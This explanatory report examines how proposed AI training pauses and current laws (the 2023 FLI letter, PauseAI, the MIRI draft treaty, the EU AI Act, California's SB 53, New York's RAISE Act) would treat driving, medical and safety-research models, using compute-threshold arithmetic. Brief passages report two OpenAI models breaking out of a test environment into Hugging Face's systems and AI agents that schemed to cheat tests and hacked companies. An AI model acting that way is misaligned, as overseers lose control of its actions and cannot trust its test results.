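# What a Pause on AI Training Would Cover: General-Purpose Models, Driving, Computer Vision and Safety Research

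## What a training pause is and which work it might stop

A pause on AI training halts a defined class of AI development, either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. A pause imposed by a government is usually called a "moratorium". People who call for a pause mostly have in mind the largest general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, which they fear could spread falsehoods, displace workers or escape human control. But developers train many other kinds of AI. Car makers train driving software, medical suppliers train programs that read scans, and safety researchers train models to find out what makes them misbehave. Whether a pause would stop any of that work depends on how its drafters define what must halt. The best-known proposal, an open letter of March 2023, left much of that definition open.

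### Training, inference and the counting of FLOP

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are useless. During training, a computer runs an example through the model, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It then repeats this with the next example. A training run is the whole computation that produces the finished model.

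Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, when a model gains its basic capabilities. In post-training, developers then show the model examples of good answers and reward it for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and it can also add skill, for instance at programming. Inference is running a trained model, for example to answer a question someone types into a chatbot. It ordinarily doesn't change the model's parameters.

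The common measure of a training run's scale is the FLOP, short for "floating-point operation": one addition or multiplication on a computer. For a language model of simple design, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of word pieces in the training text. For each word piece, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations, which gives the factor of six. A model with 100 billion parameters and a training text of 2 trillion word pieces would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference skips the corrections, so an answer of 1,000 word pieces from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, one six-billionth of the training run.

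That gap helps explain why so many proposals target training. A large run needs many chips working together for weeks or months, and only a few organisations can pay for it. A rule can then use a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which it applies. The measure's weakness here is that it counts only operations, so a FLOP spent on street scenes adds as much to the total as one spent on text.

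### General-purpose models and specialised systems

A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks, and its users can adapt it to more. People use ChatGPT, for example, to draft a letter to a landlord, translate a recipe or repair a spreadsheet formula. General-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far are called frontier models.

A specialised system has one task or domain. For example, the camera at a car-park barrier reads number plates but cannot translate a recipe. Proposals for a pause often call such systems "narrow AI".

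General-purpose systems differ from specialised ones in the range of tasks they can do. This has little to do with how well they perform, since computers have outdone people at certain specialised tasks for decades, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is still specialised, because it only plays chess. Breadth also doesn't determine how much harm a system can do. Number-plate readers and driving systems are both specialised, but a failed number-plate reader leaves a driver stuck at a barrier, while a failed driving system can kill someone.

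### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, set the terms of the debate with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that now has more than 31,000 signatures. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months". The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check them.

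The letter's reasons concern how broad AI's abilities are becoming and whether people can control it. Its signatories objected to a race towards systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control, and noted that AI was becoming competitive with humans "at general tasks". They asked whether society should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or outnumber and replace people. The letter does not mention cars, crashes, medical scanners or missed diagnoses.

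The institute also said it did not want a pause on AI development in general. It wanted researchers to turn to making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and aligned (behaving as people intend), and it asked for public money for technical safety research. The signatories thus hoped to see more safety work during the six months.

Two days after the letter made the news, the Future of Life Institute answered some early questions about its scope in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute wrote that the pause would not ban all AI research and development, and that people could go on using systems already on the market. The request applied only to "a very small pool of actors" able to train systems more powerful than GPT-4. Asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute replied that most researchers regarded the total computation in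 a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, though it did not give a number.

The letter concerns systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the FAQ says "larger", and the difference affects which work the pause would have stopped. If a developer improves an existing model by post-training alone, the result may well be more powerful without being larger, so the letter's wording would forbid the work but the FAQ's would allow it. If a car company trains a driving model on so much video that the run takes more FLOP than GPT-4's did, a limit on computation would cover that model even though it could not write a sentence. A test of general ability would exclude it. The institute's stated aims suggest that it did not want to stop the car company, but the computation measure it proposed could have done so.

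The letter was a public appeal and was not drafted as a statute, so it would be a mistake to read too much into single words. Staff at the institute wrote it with advice from AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. The institute said its FAQ did not necessarily reflect their views.

One of the FAQ's examples does not fit the pause's narrow scope well. To persuade readers who thought the danger exaggerated, the institute cited research from 2022 in which a model meant to generate therapeutic drugs could also generate new biochemical weapons. A pause on models larger than GPT-4 would not have covered specialised systems of that kind. The institute partly answered this by writing that AI "of any capacity" can cause harm and that it had supported other measures against such harm, including the European Union's AI Act.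 On this view, a pause addresses one kind of danger, and ordinary regulation has to deal with the rest.

The precedent the institute cited, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, also covered only some of the research in its field. Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted experiments with the technique because of possible hazards, while other research in biology continued. The conference then prohibited certain experiments and drew up rules under which others could proceed.

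### From the letter to December 2026

The pause did not happen. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the letter when it became public. According to press reports quoted in the forum discussion of *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), Elon Musk, one of the most prominent signatories, had incorporated a company named X.AI on 9 March, before the letter came out, and by mid-April was hiring engineers and securing thousands of processors to compete with OpenAI. The institute believed that the laboratories would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to carry on. No government stepped in, and more than three years later Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote that there were still no formal agreements to pause or slow down.

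Musk's signature also drew an early version of the complaint that a pause on language models exempts other dangerous AI. A Forbes article quoted in the same discussion objected that he had willingly put unfinished driving software into Tesla cars, making everyone on the road a tester whether or not they had agreed.

Calls to slow down returned with more force in 2026, after failures with AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these workers then asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. OpenAI paused frontier training in August, according to *OpenAI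 Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It halted work on its most capable models again in September. That same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until at least January, though its chief executive still called a stop or pause of AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on superintelligence in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. A day later, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible,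 which on its face is much broader than anything the 2023 letter asked for.

### Two meanings of "safety-relevant"

A proposal to exempt safety-relevant AI from a pause could mean either of two things, and an argument for one does not apply to the other.

The phrase may refer to safety-critical systems, whose failure can directly injure or kill people. A driving system that misses a pedestrian is a clear example. A program that reads brain scans is a less direct one, because a doctor may catch its mistake before it harms the patient. The phrase may instead refer to safety research, which aims to make AI less dangerous. This includes alignment, testing models for dangerous abilities (known as evaluation), and security against theft and break-outs. An engineer who trains a car to keep its lane is working on a safety-critical system but isn't necessarily doing safety research, whereas testing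 whether a chatbot deceives its users is safety research even if the model is never used for driving.

A government might want a pause to cover safety-critical systems because their mistakes can kill people, including bystanders who never accepted the risk. It might also want to exempt them, because a driving system poses little of the threat that the 2023 signatories feared, and because engineers repair some faults through further training, so a halt could leave cars on the road with a known defect.

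The case for exempting safety research from a pause is that the pause is supposed to buy time for it. Anthropic has followed that reasoning in its trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Models it has cleared for internal use remain available for safety and security research during the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). But some safety research needs a powerful model to study, which somebody has to train first, and a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. An exemption could therefore let through some of the training that the pause was meant to prevent.

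This leaves several questions. Where do proposals and laws draw the line between general-purpose models and other AI, and on which side do driving and vision systems fall? Is it consistent to stop training chatbots on safety grounds while driving systems continue to train? Would companies that develop both frontier models and specialised products move staff and chips to exempt work, or lobby to widen the exemption? And could an inspector in a data centre full of identical chips tell permitted work from work that has to stop?

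## How proposals and laws separate general-purpose models from other AI

A rule that stops large chatbots but leaves driving software alone needs a test that officials can apply, preferably before a training run begins. Existing proposals and laws use four: the amount of computation in the training run, the finished model's abilities, the range of tasks it can do, and a list of exempt uses. Drafters usually combine them because each one alone stops some harmless systems and allows some dangerous ones.

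### Four tests and their errors

A compute threshold is the easiest criterion to apply. Before a training run starts, the developer can estimate its total compute from the size of the model and the amount of data, and an inspector can compare that estimate with the number of chips and how long they will run. But a threshold also stops very large specialised models.

A fixed threshold also lets through more capable models every year, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. The paper cites an estimate that the computation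 needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train today could be matched with about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP (10²⁴/3⁴) in four years. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), therefore provides for lowering its thresholds as algorithms improve. Lowering a threshold to keep up with language models, however, also makes it cover a larger number of specialised systems, even if those systems have not changed.

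Capability tests address what people fear more directly. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause certain research and development whenever a model fails. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work until they reach agreed safety thresholds. A driving model that cannot write malicious code or plan the making of a pathogen would pass, without anyone having to decide whether it was specialised. A drug-design model that could also design poisons, like the one the Future of Life Institute cited in 2023, might fail.

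Limiting training by capability is difficult because evaluators need a model to test. Scher and colleagues would prefer this kind of limit, but they write that before a new AI is trained, nobody can confidently predict what it will do. Evaluators can test unfinished versions during a run, but a version that fails already has the ability the drafters wanted to prevent.

Some campaigners define a ban only by the outcome they want to prevent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute statement that calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The statement contains no FLOP figure. It plainly doesn't cover lane-keeping software, but it arguably doesn't cover any model now on sale either, so a developer can't tell whether the next training run is allowed.

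A test of generality classifies a model by how many kinds of task it can do. A pause based on this test would exempt the drug-design model and a driving model of any size, but it would stop a small, harmless model that can summarise, translate and write verse. Drafters have to decide how many kinds of task make a model general, and some systems are hard to classify. A video generator, for example, can depict many subjects but produces only video.

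A government can list the uses it wants to exempt, which reassures hospitals and car makers. But such a list goes by purpose, and developers declare the purpose themselves. A company could train one broad model on text, photographs and road video and describe it as driving software. A list can also exclude honest developers whose work the drafters forgot. One that names only cars and medicine, for example, leaves out weather forecasting and the detection of crop disease. Drafters can add a phrase such as "other safe activities", but then an official has to decide what it covers.

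### PauseAI's three conditions

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes a treaty that would pause the training of "general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" until developers can guarantee their safety. It counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if any one of these conditions holds:

- the model has more than 10¹² parameters;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP;
- people expect its capabilities to exceed those of GPT-4.

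The parameter and FLOP limits overlap but differ. By the rule of thumb 6 × N × D, a model with 10¹² parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 1.7 trillion word pieces of text, and a model a tenth of that size reaches it after about 17 trillion. A very large model with little training therefore exceeds only the parameter limit, while a smaller one with a lot of training exceeds only the FLOP limit. The capability condition is meant to cover models below both limits that better data or algorithms have made dangerous. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong* concedes that such a cap is tricky to enforce, for the same reason that Scher and colleagues give.

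PauseAI says that its proposal does not target narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. It also wants to leave alone the image classifiers in self-driving cars. It deliberately left "narrow" undefined because it worried that an exemption for narrow AI would create "strong incentives to stretch the definition". A developer who passed off a broad model as narrow might then reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) under the exemption. PauseAI therefore set out the three conditions instead of defining the term.

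This makes cheating harder, but very large driving models remain as hard to classify as they were under the 2023 letter. Officials who apply only the numerical limits will stop a driving model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, while those who give weight to the word "general" in the proposal will allow it. The second reading requires a definition of "general", which PauseAI avoided giving. PauseAI's example of an image classifier doesn't help much, because a classifier is one component of a driving system, and some companies now train a single large model to do the whole job.

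The capability condition also needs the word "general" to make sense. A chess program is better than GPT-4 at chess, and a lane-keeping system is better at keeping a lane. PauseAI cannot have meant to stop either, so it must have meant ability across many tasks. In practice, the missing definition of "general" matters little as long as specialised models stay well below 10²⁵ FLOP, but it matters much more once they pass that threshold.

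The same proposal would require an international agency's approval for new training runs above a much lower size. PauseAI suggests one billion parameters. Approved runs could go ahead, but PauseAI doesn't limit the requirement to general models, so a medical supplier training a scan-reading model with two billion parameters would apparently have to apply. The group also supports a pause on relevant improvements to algorithms and computer hardware, though it expects limits on algorithms to be harder to enforce than limits on computation.

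### What MIRI's draft agreement would allow

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, goes much further than PauseAI's proposal and spells out its exemptions in more detail. Under Article IV, developers could carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP without permission. From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to report the run beforehand and hand over details of the code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve it in writing. The draft's commentary contradicts this approval requirement, describing the band as needing "reporting but not approval". The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

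These limits are low. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed ceiling. The drafters deliberately set the ceiling below the existing frontier to allow for better algorithms.

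A ceiling that low could also stop large driving and medical models, so the agreement's technical body "may authorize specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exemption could let a developer exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve a run in the middle band. Any member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could veto an exemption.

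Under Article IV, officials "may" create carve-outs for safe, narrow activities such as self-driving cars, but they are not required to. A car company would therefore have no right to an exemption, and either government could refuse one for reasons unconnected with safety, for example because the company competed with its own car makers. Scher and colleagues sound more definite in their summary of the plan, where they write that the coalition "makes explicit carve-outs" for such activities.

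Article II defines unauthorised development that breaks the Article IV limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer was really doing. It also counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training. A car maker without an exemption would therefore face the 10²³ FLOP ceiling when retraining its existing driving model, one tenth of the ceiling for a new model. It could still make corrections of less than 10²² FLOP without permission, which may be enough to repair some faults.

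The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a halt, has another version of the text. Its *Article IV* allows exemptions for the same activities, but only after a two-thirds majority of the Executive Council votes for them. In the paper, officials can grant an exemption, and it stands unless a member objects. If the council had only two members, either could block an exemption under both versions. With a larger council, the website's rule could be more generous, since two-thirds of the members could outvote a government that wanted to block an exemption. The website's version is also more lenient on medium-sized runs, because the developer may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless the agency has given notice that it needs more time.

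### How limits on algorithms and chips reach driving research

A driving exemption under Article IV would cover training runs. Article VIII deals with research, which MIRI wants to restrict because better algorithms would let developers build dangerous models below the compute limits. The paper's restricted subjects include major improvements to the training of general-purpose systems, methods for spreading training over many unmonitored sites, work on types of AI other than machine learning, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would classify restricted research as either "banned" or "controlled", and controlled research could continue under monitoring.

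The same article permits and encourages application-specific research that does not advance general cognitive abilities. Its examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. It doesn't name driving, but self-driving cars would fit reasonably well under robotics.

This protection is weaker than it looks because methods move easily between fields. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, came from researchers working on machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. If a driving team found a way to learn from video with a tenth of the usual computation, its work would begin as application-specific research but become a restricted discovery once somebody noticed that the method also worked on text. Under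 the draft, each country would set up a secure system for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries.

The website's version protects driving research even less. *Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lacks the clause that permits application-specific work, and it restricts any improvement to "methods used to create frontier models" that would raise capability or efficiency. *Article II* defines those methods to include network architectures, training algorithms and data selection, all of which driving teams work on. Read literally, the text could restrict a better way of choosing video clips for training if the same method would also improve a language model.

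Both versions restrict research into designing more efficient AI chips. Makers of driving systems have good reason to want such chips, because a car has to run its driving model on a computer that draws little power. An exemption for self-driving vehicles under Article IV would not lift this restriction, so a company could have permission to train its driving model and still be unable to develop the chip it wanted to run it on.

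MIRI acknowledges that its draft treaty's definition of AI may be too broad and says that it should not apply to obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers and image recognition. It also intends the research limits to be narrow. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance says that many AI activities "would likely still be allowed" in a long moratorium, and gives narrow AI for biological and medical problems as an example. But officials would apply the treaty's text, not MIRI's intentions. If delay posed a security risk, the Director-General could also change the boundary of restricted research immediately, and the change could stand for 30 days before the council had to agree.

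### Definitions already in law

Laws on advanced models in the European Union, California and New York require developers to document, test or report on those models. No law in these places pauses AI training. A legislature that decided on a pause would probably start from the definitions in the existing laws, because companies and regulators already use them.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models the Commission considers general-purpose, and its *General FAQ* summarises the test. A model ordinarily counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission says this amount of compute is typical for models with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset.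 By the 6 × N × D rule, a model of that size would have to train on about 17 trillion word pieces to reach 10²³ FLOP.

The condition on output is the main reason specialised systems fall outside the definition. A driving model that produces steering commands generates no language, pictures or film, so it doesn't meet the ordinary test however much computation it takes. The Commission also allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets both conditions may fall outside the definition if it lacks significant generality, and a smaller model may fall inside if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), specialised models for transcribing speech, sharpening images, forecasting weather or playing games fall outside the definition even above 10²³ FLOP. Transcription models need the exception because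 they meet the output condition by generating text, even though they only transcribe speech.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider then has further duties on testing, incident reporting and security. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. These rules apply only to general-purpose models, so a driving model that isn't general-purpose doesn't become subject to them merely by passing 10²⁵ FLOP.

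Many specialised products are adapted from general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies such a model becomes a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. A medical supplier that used 5% as much to teach a language model to describe scans would not become a provider, though the company that built the original model would keep its own duties. Anyone drafting a pause on these lines would have to specify whether such adaptations could continue. The guidelines alone could not settle this, because they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

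California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes generality an explicit condition. It covers "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A driving model of any size would probably not meet the condition on generality of output.

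New York's RAISE Act, in the form the legislature passed in June 2025, used the same 10²⁶ figure together with a training cost of more than $100 million. It did not require the model to be general-purpose, so a sufficiently large and expensive driving model would have met the definition. Later amendments brought the act close to California's wording. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lead sponsors of three state laws, cites general-purpose AI agents that had schemed to cheat tests and hacked companies as reasons for concern.

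Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published a framework in June proposing rules for governments to adopt, mainly the US federal government. The rules would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a tenth of California's threshold. They would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, a condition meant to limit the rules to very large companies.

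The framework's definition of a covered developer does not require its models to be general-purpose. A company that trained a driving model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent $2 billion a year on AI research would meet it. Anthropic's introduction describes covered models as those capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and the required tests concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. The car company might therefore have to publish a formal finding that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. This would be a nuisance under a duty to test and report, but a pause that used the same definition would stop the driving model.

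Anthropic expects that dangerous models may eventually need less computation, and suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense. For now, a small company could train a dangerous model without being covered by Anthropic's rule, as long as its revenue and spending stayed below the rule's thresholds.

### A line around automated research

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that more than 1,200 AI workers published in July 2026, defines its scope by activity. The signatories asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were concerned that leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research,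 and that nobody knows how much this would speed up progress.

Unlike a limit on model size, the letter's concern depends on whether a model automates AI development. A modest model that continuously designs and runs training experiments would be central to that concern, while an enormous model that only steers cars would fall outside it. A pause on automated AI development would therefore leave most specialised products alone without needing to define them.

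Slowing automated AI development could also affect companies that build driving models. A car company can use AI agents to write training code, choose data and test new designs for its driving model, which on a plain reading counts as automated AI development. It is unclear whether the signatories would want to slow this work, because they asked only for tools, as Nolan reports, and did not draft a rule.

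### Villasenor's objection and the best reply

John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubted in 2023 that anyone could draw such lines well. In Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, he asked what size of system a moratorium would cover, which metric would define size, who would measure it and whether regulators could write a size limit without loopholes. He also asked whether a moratorium would cover related research as well as the training of large systems, since some of that research could let developers get the same power from a smaller model or a shorter training run.

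Several of these questions now have workable answers. European and American legislators have both adopted the number of operations as their measure. The MIRI draft specifies how to count operations when chips use different number formats, and it names the inspectors who would check the total. Scher and colleagues give the best general reply. They grant that computation is only a proxy, but defend it because nobody can forecast a model's abilities. They also argue that a number prevents disputes about the meaning of words, and they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Such a limit can be useful even if nobody can show that tests just below it are safe and tests just above it are not.

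The history of that treaty is less encouraging for exemptions. It did not cover peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for excavation, which the two governments left to a separate agreement. They signed that agreement in 1976 and put the same 150-kiloton limit on each individual explosion, because a peaceful blast could otherwise have served as a weapons test. The equivalent for AI would be to hold driving models to the same ceiling as chatbots, which an exemption for driving is supposed to avoid.

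Villasenor's point about related technologies is harder to answer. If drafters don't restrict algorithms, a compute limit becomes about three times weaker each year, at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. Restricting algorithms, as Article VIII does, would also restrict laboratories that work on driving and medical imaging. A list of exempt products cannot remove this problem, though Villasenor's objection does not show that a threshold is impossible.

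### Five systems under each rule

The table below applies the rules to five imaginary systems, each trained from scratch after the rules take effect. They are a chatbot, a video generator, a driving model that outputs steering commands, a protein model that proposes new protein sequences, and a tumour detector that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Training the chatbot takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the driving model and the video generator 2 × 10²⁵ each, the protein model 2 × 10²⁴ and the tumour detector 10²⁰. These are round figures chosen to show where the rules differ, and real systems may be larger or smaller. Every developer is assumed to meet any revenue or spending test.

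The rules are least consistent in how they handle the protein model's possible danger. Anthropic lists biological weapons as a risk, but the model is too small for Anthropic's rule to cover. MIRI's limit would stop the model, although officials could then exempt it as medical technology.

| Rule | Chatbot | Driving model | Tumour detector | Video generator | Protein model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
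| PauseAI's proposal | Pause | Pause, unless officials treat it as narrow | No pause | Pause, unless officials treat it as narrow | No pause, unless they expect it to exceed GPT-4 |
| MIRI draft, as in Scher and colleagues | Ban | Ban, unless officials grant the driving exemption | No approval needed | Ban, unless officials judge it safe | Ban, unless officials exempt it, perhaps as medical technology |
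| EU test, as the European Commission explains it | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk | Outside the ordinary test | Outside | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk | Probably outside, as protein sequences are not language |
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | Frontier model | Outside: too small and not general | Outside | Outside: too small | Outside |
| Anthropic's framework | Developer has duties | Developer has duties, though the listed risks hardly apply | No duties | Developer has duties | No duties: too small |
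| *Pacing the Frontier* | Relevant if it automates AI research | Not relevant, unless AI agents develop it | Not relevant, unless AI agents develop it | Not relevant, unless AI agents develop it | Not relevant, unless AI agents develop it |

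## Autonomous driving as a test of the line

The imaginary driving model in the table above was easy to classify because it produced only steering commands. The driving systems that companies build in 2026 are harder to classify because they combine several models. Some of these models write text or generate video, and some began as general-purpose models.

### How companies build a driving system

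Engineers traditionally divided driving among separate modules. A perception module finds vehicles, people and lane markings in the sensor data, a prediction module estimates where other road users will go, and a planning module chooses the car's path. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers can debug and improve each module separately, but that the fixed interfaces between modules may not suit situations the designers didn't foresee. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has moved towards fewer and larger models. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the older arrangement, with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, as impossible to maintain at scale.

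*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner from Waymo's researchers that uses methods close to those behind chatbots. The researchers trained transformers on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The planner receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights over the past five seconds, but no pictures. It predicts how eight road users will move over the next eleven seconds. The researchers represented movement as small steps from a fixed list, so the model predicts the next step much as a language model predicts the next piece of text.

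An end-to-end network replaces the chain of modules with a single model that turns sensor data into a path or steering commands. Developers train all its parts together, so an error in the path leads to corrections throughout the network. Tesla has used this design for city driving since version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which still needs a driver's supervision in customers' cars. When such a network makes a bad decision, engineers struggle to find out why. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made a related complaint about competitors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best models hallucinate and that a car cannot start over after a mistake. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument because it has spent more than 15 years on a costlier approach. Its own system also learns end to end, but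 it produces a list of objects and road features along the way, and a separate validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

Vision-language models take in images and text and produce text. A vision-language-action model also produces an action, such as a path for a car. To build EMMA, Hwang and colleagues at Waymo fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small general-purpose model from Google. EMMA receives camera video and an instruction such as "turn left", and writes the car's future positions as coordinates in ordinary text. When the researchers also trained it to describe the important objects and state a driving decision before giving the path, planning improved by up to 6.7%. EMMA was a research model that could not use lidar (laser ranging) or radar, and it needed more computation than conventional driving models.

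Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-R1 uses a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason, which Nvidia post-trained on driving and other physical tasks. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) compares Cosmos-Reason with general-purpose models on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes. Cosmos-Reason answered 66.2% correctly, against 62.2% for Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model of similar size, and 59.6% for OpenAI's older GPT-4V. The specialised training helped, but the general-purpose models could already answer most of the questions.

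Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current design, which has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data so the car can react at once. The slow part is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. It helps with rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce the outputs of the large "teacher" models, a method called distillation.

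Companies also train simulators, which generate artificial sensor data that changes in response to what the driving model does. Waymo (2026) built one, the Waymo World Model, on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments, and post-trained it to produce lidar data as well as video. An engineer can type a request for snow or a tornado. According to Waymo, most of the industry trains its simulators from scratch on its own road recordings. The British company Wayve makes simulators specifically for driving. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes controls for the car's speed, the country, the time of day, the weather and the position of other vehicles. GAIA-2's successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. A list of exempt products that names only "self-driving vehicles"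 might leave simulators out, because a simulator never steers a car on a road.

### How large a driving run could be

Driving companies have enough chips to cross every compute threshold in the previous section. Data Center Dynamics' *Tesla's 50,000 GPU Cortex supercomputer went live in Q4 2024* describes a cluster of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Texas. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the chips achieve 40% of that on average, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other, the cluster's speed is:

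50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

It would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours and reach about 5 × 10²⁵ in 30 days.

Tesla has since expanded its computing capacity. Its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists Cortex 1, already in production, at more than 100,000 H100 equivalents. Under the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days.

| Total computation | Rule that uses this figure | 50,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
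|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft: reporting and approval begin | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI draft: ceiling for post-training | 83 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft: ceiling for a new model | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | PauseAI's limit; EU presumption of systemic risk | 5.8 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York | 58 days | 29 days |

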